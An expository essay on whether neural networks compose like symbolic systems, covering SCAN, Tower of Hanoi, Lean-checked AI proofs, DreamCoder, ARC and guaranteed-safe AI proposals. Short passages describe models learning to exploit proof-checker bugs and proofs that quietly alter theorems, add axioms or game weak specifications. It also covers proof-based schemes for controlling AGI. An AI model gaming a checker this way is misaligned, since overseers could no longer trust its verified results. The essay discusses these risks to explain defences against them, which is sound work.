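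*Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reported that several specialised methods had solved the "jump" test, but ordinary networks still struggled with it. Its method added a small piece of explicit structure, a table for translating single words into actions. In 2022 researchers at Google got a large language model to solve at least 99 per cent of every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences, from 14 examples. They prompted it to split each command into simpler commands and translate those in turn. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached only 16 per cent, which suggests that much of the success came from the procedure people supplied.

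### Practice on many small languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a more ambitious answer in *Nature*, a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small language. An invented word might mean "red" in one episode and "repeat the last colour three times" in the next. In each episode, the network received some examples and had to translate new phrases into rows of coloured dots. Memorising a word's meaning was useless because it changed between episodes, so training rewarded the network for working out meanings from the examples and recombining them.

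The researchers compared the network with 25 people, who studied 14 examples from one such language. The people answered about 81 per cent of new phrases correctly, and the network about 82 per cent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake, such as producing one dot for each word. The researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training, so this resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. The human score is slight evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, or at least shows that people are less reliable with a new language than the example about John suggests.

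Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the network was not systematic in a human way. They found that 179 of its 200 test languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if the names of words and colours were ignored. The network could therefore have memorised patterns of rules and used the examples only to fill in the names. They also ran every test question ten times. In the worst language, the network got 41 per cent right. It often confused that language's words for "twice" and "three times", although several examples clearly showed what "three times" meant.

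The three languages that Woydt and colleagues describe as worst are weak evidence of average performance, and the rules in some of them allowed more than one reading. But a person who had understood "twice" would be unlikely to get it right in one answer and wrong in the next for no visible reason. Their standard is that a system that has learned to compose should consistently avoid such unsystematic errors. Woydt and colleagues think networks have not yet met this standard, and that hybrids with explicit symbols are a promising way to meet it.

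### What scale adds

Current language models are far larger than these networks and have seen far more combinations of words. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied the effect of size using artificial tasks they could control completely. Each task added together a few components, called modules, with different weights. Three modules can be chosen from sixteen in 560 ways. They trained ordinary networks, with no built-in division into parts, on some combinations and tested them on others.

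As Redhardt and colleagues increased the size of the networks and the number of training tasks, performance on new combinations became almost perfect. The number of tasks the networks needed to see grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also proved that a network can approximate every task in a family built by combining modules, to any desired accuracy, with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules. A network that stored each combination separately would need far more units.

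They then looked for the modules inside the networks. In one version, a network saw only examples of correct answers and was never told which modules a task used. A linear readout, which multiplies activity by fixed weights and adds up the results, could not recover the modules from this input, but it recovered them from the network's third layer with an R² of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. The same type of operation recovers John from S, but here training had produced the representation.

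Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise properties of objects in images and tested them on combinations of properties missing from training. Accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of properties and combinations helped.

The two results are compatible, because Redhardt and colleagues also found that the training tasks had to cover the possibilities well enough. Each module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's "jump" test deliberately breaks a similar condition by never combining "jump" with another word in training. Scale therefore answers part of the challenge, since a large network can learn to recombine things it has seen in many combinations. But a person can use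 "dax" in new combinations after hearing it only once. Language models can often do the same with a new word defined in a prompt, perhaps because their training text contains many new words followed by examples of their use.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Composition can also mean carrying out one step after another. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested this with puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

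The models they tested, which wrote out long chains of thought, solved small versions and began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle, then tried to move the fifth disk on move 23, although the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. After many more illegal moves, it wrote at move 63 of 127 that it had finished.

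*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves measures the length of an answer rather than its difficulty. It reports preliminary tests in which several models, when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks (32,767 moves), nearly always wrote a correct one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same kind of argument about people, who understand longer sentences with pencil and paper, which suggests that memory was the limit rather than knowledge of the language. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one shows little about whether a model can follow the steps.

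Occasional slips over a longer answer do not alone explain the collapse. If a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time and is equally likely to make a mistake at every move, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66 per cent of the time (0.95^(255/31)). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect at five disks, almost never found a correct solution in its reasoning at eight or more. Its mistakes also came earlier in some larger puzzles than in smaller ones.

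The evidence from another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, was weaker. The first version of the Apple paper included unsolvable cases, which the researchers later removed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models could solve very large river puzzles when a solution existed. However, they still had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time.

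All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact point at which they failed is weak evidence about current ones. Later in 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They asked a small language model for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. A conventional program organised the calls and counted the votes, so explicit structure again kept the steps in order.

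*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, cites a January 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He reported that recent models can combine two or three known facts without writing out the steps, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Such results make it hard to maintain that networks cannot compose at all, but they concern short chains of facts, and a model that can combine three may still fail on a longer chain.

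### Good behaviour and guarantees

Even if a network behaves compositionally on every test, no one can guarantee that it always will. In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), researchers trained many copies of the same recurrent network to apply simple functions one after another. A few learned a compositional solution, and which ones did depended on seemingly minor factors, such as the order of the training tasks. Results for the lexicon method on SCAN varied similarly, with most versions reaching 99 per cent in at least one training run but not necessarily in all. A developer can test the copies and keep a good one, but the network's design does not determine whether a given copy will learn a compositional solution.

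Redhardt and colleagues' theorem leaves this gap open because it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism that enforces systematicity is therefore still reasonable, even though their argument gave little reason to expect the progress networks have made.

For a small enough task, testing can replace such a mechanism. SCAN has only 20,910 commands, so an engineer can run a finished network on all of them, and a perfect score is as good as a proof for that network. Exhaustive testing becomes impossible once commands can contain other commands without limit. Tools for verifying neural networks can cover infinitely many inputs within numerical bounds, but nobody has a way to fit every possible English sentence within such bounds.

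An explicit program for the Tower of Hanoi can be proved correct for any number of disks. To move n disks from peg A to peg C, the usual program moves the top n − 1 disks to peg B, moves the largest disk to C, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If this works for n − 1 disks, it works for n, because the largest disk never gets in the way of a smaller one. It works for one disk, so it works for any number. The proof holds even if a language model wrote the program and would fail on eight disks without it.

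## Can learned models write the symbolic part, and do the advantages survive?

Researchers now build whole systems that divide the work as in the Tower of Hanoi example. A learned model writes the explicit part (a program, a proof or a set of rules), and a conventional program checks it. The model does much of the handwork that made XCON and Cyc so expensive, but this does not guarantee that people can still verify or read the result.

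### Propose and check

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system of this kind, which wrote proofs in Lean. One of its problems was to show that, for every whole number n from 9 upwards,

((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!

is a perfect square, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The system worked in a loop:

1. People wrote the statement in Lean, without a proof.
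2. The model proposed a first step, which was to try n + 1 as the number whose square this is.
3. Lean applied the step and returned what remained to be proved, namely that the expression equals (n + 1)².
4. The model called standard algebra routines, and Lean confirmed the equation. Dividing the two factorials by n! gives (n + 2)(n + 1) and n + 1, and the difference between these is (n + 1)².
5. OpenAI added the finished proof to the training data, retrained the model, and tried it on harder statements.

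If the model had proposed n + 2, it would have got stuck at step 4, since for n = 9 the expression is 100 and 11² is 121. The failed attempt would only have wasted some computing time. After eight rounds the system proved 41.2 per cent of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems in formal languages. The previous best was 29.3 per cent.

As with any proof kernel, the checker alone guarantees that a proof is valid, whether the model reasoned well, guessed or copied. A better model only reduces the time needed to find one. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one valid proof.

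Weaker checks lack this property. Suppose a set of tests passes one faulty program in 10,000. On an easy task, where the model gets one program in 1,000 right, about 9 per cent of the programs that pass will be faulty. On a hard task, where it gets one in 100,000 right, about 91 per cent will be. The tests are equally strict in both cases, but the model writes far fewer correct programs on the hard task.

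Training can also teach a model to exploit a bug in a proof checker. If the bug lets one false statement through during training, the training loop adds that "proof" to the training data, which makes the model more likely to produce others like it. A mathematician who found a bug in Lean would probably report it. The more attempts a system makes, the more important it is that the checker is correct.

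### How DreamCoder extended its own language

MYCIN could never step outside the vocabulary its authors gave it. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that adds to its own. It receives small tasks, each defined by a few examples, such as some lists of numbers and the same lists in order. It then cycles through three phases:

- In the wake phase, it searches for programs that reproduce the examples, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely.
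- In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions have in common and makes the useful ones into new functions.
- In the dreaming phase, it generates random programs in the enlarged language, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network to predict which program solves which task. It also trains on solutions from the wake phase.

A toy version shows what the abstraction phase achieves. Suppose the language has only ">", the names of the inputs, and if(c, x, y), which means x when c is true and y otherwise. The larger of a and b is then

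if(>(a, b), a, b),

which has six symbols, leaving out brackets and commas. For the largest of three numbers, that whole expression has to take the place of a, in both of the positions where a occurs:

if(>(if(>(a, b), a, b), c), if(>(a, b), a, b), c).

Written with only if and >, the largest of three numbers takes 16 symbols and the largest of four takes 36. The same pattern recurs, so the system defines max(x, y) as if(>(x, y), x, y). The definition takes nine symbols, one for the name, two for the inputs and six for the body. The largest of three numbers is now max(max(a, b), c).

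| | Symbols without max | Symbols with max |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of max | – | 9 |
| Largest of two | 6 | 3 |
| Largest of three | 16 | 5 |
| Largest of four | 36 | 7 |
| Total | 58 | 24 |

DreamCoder adds a function to its library when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. (It actually uses a probability that favours short programs.) If the first task had been the only one, defining max would have raised the total from 6 symbols to 12, so the system would have left it out.

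Shorter programs are also much easier to find. There are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, ways to fill 36 places with the six original symbols, but after adding max as a seventh symbol, there are only 823,543 ways to fill seven places. Most of these strings are not valid programs, but the difference in scale remains. Ellis and colleagues report an experiment in which DreamCoder learned to sort lists with five function calls, after less than ten minutes of search. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and they estimated that brute force would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

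People can read the five-call version as "take the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on", but the 32-call version, which computes the same thing, is cryptic. The researchers added the label "nth largest" after the system had built the function, so the label carries the risks that Wentworth described. Language models have since overtaken DreamCoder as a practical way to write programs, partly because they learn from human code that already contains and names functions like max.

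### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) applied the loop to mathematics on a much larger scale with AlphaProof. Its network suggests next steps for an unfinished Lean proof and estimates how much work is left. A tree search, similar to a chess program's, then explores the most promising steps. The network trains on each proof that Lean accepts.

The team needed far more problems than mathematicians had written in Lean, so it used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the problem, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof tried to refute each statement as well as prove it, and either result was a valid Lean proof to learn from. For the hardest competition problems, the system also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

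At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved one. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

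A year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on that year's problems within the contestants' time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language without Lean, so a model can find difficult proofs without a formal checker. But three former medallists had to grade the answers, and the mathematician Terence Tao had remarked a month earlier that nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training.

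### The 722 manuscripts

The shortage of graders became a public problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released a collection of mathematics from an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

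Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to a success rate of about 9 per cent. The company claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. About 156 of the 372 (42 per cent) came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

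OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction from it. The company revised another fourteen, some to repair a proof and at least one to update a citation. Three out of 722 is a very low withdrawal rate, but it reflects both how good the manuscripts were and how little anyone had checked by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

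Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, one with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports further corrections to flaws that had invalidated some manuscripts' conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, and worried mainly about the majority without Lean proofs. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve.

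### Seventeen million lines, checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

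The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks.

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already part of mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in mathlib.
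4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that so many checkers were used because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. All of them worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. These precautions address the danger that a model might find a flaw in a checker.

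On the same day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it. The draft is a small fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof, but no machine could check it in its existing form.

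### Programs that come with proofs

Many mathematical problems have already been stated precisely, but software usually starts with a vague request. A model that delivers verified code therefore has to write a specification, a program, and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. *Verina*, a benchmark from 2025, contains 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores these three parts separately. In its first published tests, with one attempt at each part, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61 per cent of the tasks, an adequate specification for 51 per cent, and a complete proof for under 4 per cent.

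*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove them correct. Success varied greatly with the language, from 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny to 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, though the tasks were not the same in each. Dafny passes most of the logical work to an automatic solver, so the model often has to supply only hints. One such hint is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant would be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Given this, the solver can complete the proof. In Lean the model usually has to write out much more of the proof itself.

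Success rates have since risen steeply. Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops AI for verification, announced in May that its coding agent Aleph had scored 100 per cent on Verina, and said the benchmark's creators had confirmed the result. It also claimed 94 per cent on VeriSoftBench, which takes its proof tasks from existing Lean software projects, compared with 69 per cent for a competing system, Aristotle, and 65 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company reported these figures itself, but some improvement is not surprising, since AI systems also became much better at proving mathematical theorems in the same period.

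Proofs in real projects are harder than isolated exercises mainly because they rely on definitions scattered over many files. Other failures are easier to overlook because the proof still compiles. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, people describe such proofs whose writer has altered the theorem or assumed extra axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes any extra ones. Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, if one exists, shows whether it was altered.

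Often it doesn't, because the model wrote the specification too. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the model specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof of that. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each. A person who reads specifications quickly may well miss the omission, as the participants in the capture-the-flag experiments missed many faults.

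### Programs for ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) gives a few pairs of coloured grids instead of a written specification. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Researchers have tried three main approaches.

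The first approach was to write by hand a language of grid operations, such as "crop to the largest object", and search for a combination that reproduces the examples. Johan Sokol Wind won a 2020 competition this way. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a hand-designed system that represents objects by binding vectors to roles, much as Smolensky did for John and Mary. It solved 94.5 per cent of the puzzles in Sort-of-ARC, a much simpler set, but few of those in ARC itself. A hand-written puzzle language has the same weakness as MYCIN's vocabulary, because the search cannot find a rule that the operations cannot express.

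Language models allowed programs to draw on a larger vocabulary of operations. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that worked. The third approach is to ask a model for the answer grid directly, usually after a long chain of thought.

| System | Date | What it produces | Test set | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
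| Wind | 2020 | combinations of hand-written operations | hidden test set of the original ARC | about 20% |
| Joffe and Eliasmith | 2025 | programs in a hand-designed language | ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set | 3.0% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | June 2024 | Python programs | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set | 43% |
| OpenAI's o3 (preview) | December 2024 | answers | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set | 76%, or 88% with far more computing |
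| Jeremy Berman, with Grok 4 | September 2025 | instructions in English | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set | 29% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | answers | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set | 85% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the later name for the original collection. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, is harder, and the released version of o3 scored about 3 per cent on it. Scores on different sets are therefore not comparable, but the trend fairly clearly favours direct answers. Berman switched from the Python programs he had used in 2024 to English instructions, because some rules that are easy to describe are awkward to code.

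The programs are still useful. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) trained similar networks on the same puzzles, some to write programs and others to answer directly, and the two kinds solved different puzzles. The programs did better on rules that required exact calculation or combined several ideas, while the direct answers did better on rules that depended on a looser visual impression.

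A program can also be tested on the examples before anyone trusts it, which isn't possible with a directly produced grid. But the test is weak, because three or four examples don't fully specify the task. If the largest shape happens to be red in every example, "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape" both pass, but they will give different answers if the largest shape in the new grid is blue.

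### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof is useful only if the formal statement it proves matches the intended one, and translating ordinary language into formal statements is error-prone. Some errors come from conventions that a reader may not know. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. A model that translates a problem about ordinary subtraction into these numbers can turn a true claim, such as 3 − 5 + 5 = 3, into a false one, because the left side becomes 5. It can also make a false claim provable. Contradictory assumptions are worse because every conclusion follows from them, as when a translation accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd.

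In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated about 25 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly. Reported accuracy later rose well above 90 per cent, but *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) shows that such figures can be misleading. Ospanov and colleagues combined a system reported to translate 97 per cent of problems correctly with one that proved 69 per cent of formal statements. If both figures had held and the errors were unrelated, the combination would have solved about 67 per cent of the problems. When people checked the proved theorems against the original questions, they found that it had solved about 36 per cent.

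Much of the gap came from the benchmark. People had written its formal statements, and more than half differed in some way from the informal problems, often by being simpler. Researchers had used the benchmark to measure progress for years without noticing these mismatches. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected both the formal and informal versions, the best combination reached 70 per cent.

How much this threatens a proof depends on how much formal text someone has to read. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines, on top of definitions that mathematicians already used. Another result needed more judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists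 checked that the formal statement expressed the right problem before they said they were satisfied. The Lean proof has about a million lines, but they could concentrate on the statement of the theorem.

A library is harder to check in this way, because readers rely on every definition in it. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company Axiom used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. As with mathlib, somebody still has to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones, and a mistake in an early definition would affect everything built on it. Some mistakes will be easy to notice because they make a theorem known to be true unprovable. But a definition that is slightly too narrow may make the theorems easier to prove, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

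### Proofs that nobody has read

A formal proof's de Bruijn factor is its length divided by the length of the human proof, as the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains. Axiom's translation has about 2,090 lines of Lean for each page of the Stacks Project. The Yang–Mills proof has roughly 870 for each page of its 1,147-page prose version. At 45 lines to a printed page, these are factors of about 46 and 19. The comparison is crude, because a formal proof has to include background that a paper can cite, but it shows why few people would choose to read the Lean version.

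The prose version does not necessarily help. The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee said they did not claim to fully understand it. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts in OpenAI's October collection "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Others thought better of the manuscripts they saw. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that they cited other people's work well.

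A prose proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not correspond. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. But a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true would have been studying an argument that Lean had not checked. Similarly, a language model's explanation of its own answer may not match how it produced that answer.

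No one yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not understand all of its arguments, which fill 175,187 files. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, welcomed the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

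Explicit structure still helps readers follow a proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. It isolates one hard estimate about prime numbers, and a separate Lean check confirms that the hypothesis follows from this estimate and a second intermediate result. A reader can therefore assume these two results, follow the rest of the argument, and return to their proofs later. But people had to find the useful divisions after the proof was finished, because the loop that produced it rewarded proofs that Lean accepted and did not test for clarity.

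A developer can build such a test into the training loop, as DreamCoder did with its preference for short programs. But understanding is harder to measure than length. A model trained to score well on a simple measure of readability might learn to write short proofs that hide the difficult steps inside powerful automatic routines.

### Turning a trained policy into a tree

The systems described so far produce a program or proof from a problem. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead starts with a neural network already trained to act. Its method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree then replaces the network, so any proof about the tree applies to the system in use.

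Copying the network's choices from recordings of its play works badly. A tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into positions that the network never reached, and the recordings do not show how to recover from them. VIPER therefore works like this:

1. Let the current tree play, and record the states it reaches. (The network plays the first round.)
2. Ask the network what it would have done in each state.
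3. Give each state a weight according to how much a wrong choice would cost there.
4. Fit a new tree to all the examples collected so far, and go back to step 1. At the end, keep the tree that plays best.

The weights come from the network's estimates of future reward, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. The weight of s is the largest value of Q(s, a) minus the smallest. If the two available actions are worth 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1, and a wrong choice makes little difference. If they are worth 10 and −50, the weight is 60. A small tree can then use its few branches for the states where a wrong choice would lose the most reward.

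Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of the video game Pong, where a paddle must block a ball. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes. Each path through a tree is a short list of comparisons, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, so a solver could combine the paths with the equations for the ball's motion and search for a case where the paddle misses. The solver found one, but after the researchers lengthened the paddle slightly, it proved that the tree would never miss. For cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they proved that a tree keeps the pole stable near the upright position.

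Larger trees are harder to verify. The tree for the real Atari version of Pong had 769 nodes, and the researchers proved only a more limited property, that small changes to its input would not alter its choice. The tree also took the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, while the network it imitated took the screen image. Somebody had to write the program that turned the pixels into those numbers, and a proof about the tree does not cover mistakes in that program.

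Trees can also grow large even when the underlying rule is simple. Suppose a policy should move right exactly when the ball's position x is greater than the paddle's position y, and each is a whole number from 1 to 100. A single unit of a neural network can compute x − y. A tree that compares one variable at a time with a fixed number has to approximate the diagonal line between the two cases with a staircase:

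1. Each leaf of the tree covers a rectangle of positions and gives the same answer everywhere in it.
2. No leaf can contain two positions where x and y are equal. A rectangle containing (3, 3) and (7, 7) also contains (7, 3), where the answer is different. The 100 such positions therefore need 100 leaves.
3. By the same reasoning, the 99 positions where x is one more than y need 99 leaves of their own.

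The tree needs at least 199 leaves, or at least 1,999 if positions run from 1 to 1,000. If a designer supplies x − y as an extra input, two leaves are enough. An image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the pixel combinations a tree would need to recognise a pedestrian.

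## Can an explicit model support guarantees about an AI that acts in the world?

The proofs about Pong and cart-pole covered a tree together with equations for the ball or the pole. A programmer can get such equations from a game's code, but nobody can do that for a hospital corridor or a power grid. Anyone who wants a similar proof about a robot or a grid controller has to write a model of its surroundings and trust that model. Some prominent researchers think people should use proofs based on such models to control AI systems much more capable than today's.

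### No action without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, is to build it so that it provably satisfies human-written requirements. They reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so the AI itself can remain inscrutable as long as it has to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A DNA synthesiser would run only with a proof that its product was safe, a drone would fly only with a proof about its flight, and data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs.

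Like a proof kernel, the scheme separates finding a proof from checking it, because even an AI far cleverer than its makers cannot prove a falsehood to a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to have very strong grounds for confidence that AGI is safe, rather than for it just to turn out that way. They expect advances in automated theorem proving to make such proofs routine.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

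Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name and a general form. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

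Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, it can show that a program never recommends more than 250 milligrams of a drug, but not that the patient will survive. Evidence of safety can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing, rather than a proof that nothing will go wrong.

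Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a very capable system. Although testers examined ChatGPT for months, users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues see civil engineering as a better model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

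They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts have fully audited |
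| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

A designer can mix levels by combining a rigorous model of a robot's sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. A similar scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 5 uses compositional semantics directly, because an AI writes the specification as a combination of small parts and people audit every part. At level 7, the specification covers everything people might want in every situation, and nobody claims to know how to write such a specification.

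### A robot on a wet floor

A small example shows what a proof about a world model does and doesn't establish. A delivery robot travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react to an obstacle, and then brakes with deceleration a. It stops after

vt + v²/(2a).

1. The engineer measures v = 2 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s².
2. The robot covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before it starts to brake.
3. It covers another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it stops in 2 metres.
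4. The specification requires it to stop within 2.5 metres. The verifier confirms that it does.
5. Somebody mops the corridor. On the wet floor the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², so the braking distance becomes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres and the total becomes 3.

The proof still holds for the model, but its conclusion is false for the actual floor. A second proof checker would not have helped, because every step of the proof is correct.

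The engineer could instead specify that a may be anywhere between 1 and 2 m/s². The verifier would then reject the claim about 2.5 metres, which fails at the lower end of the range. Solving 0.5v + v²/2 = 2.5 gives a safe top speed of about 1.79 m/s, so the robot has to travel about 10 per cent more slowly, even on dry floors. The new proof also fails if spilled oil lowers a to 0.5 m/s².

### What critics doubt anyone can model

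Critics point out that the formal methods already in use offer much weaker guarantees than these proposals do. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out design errors in that part, but not a torn parachute or a defective transistor. Self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

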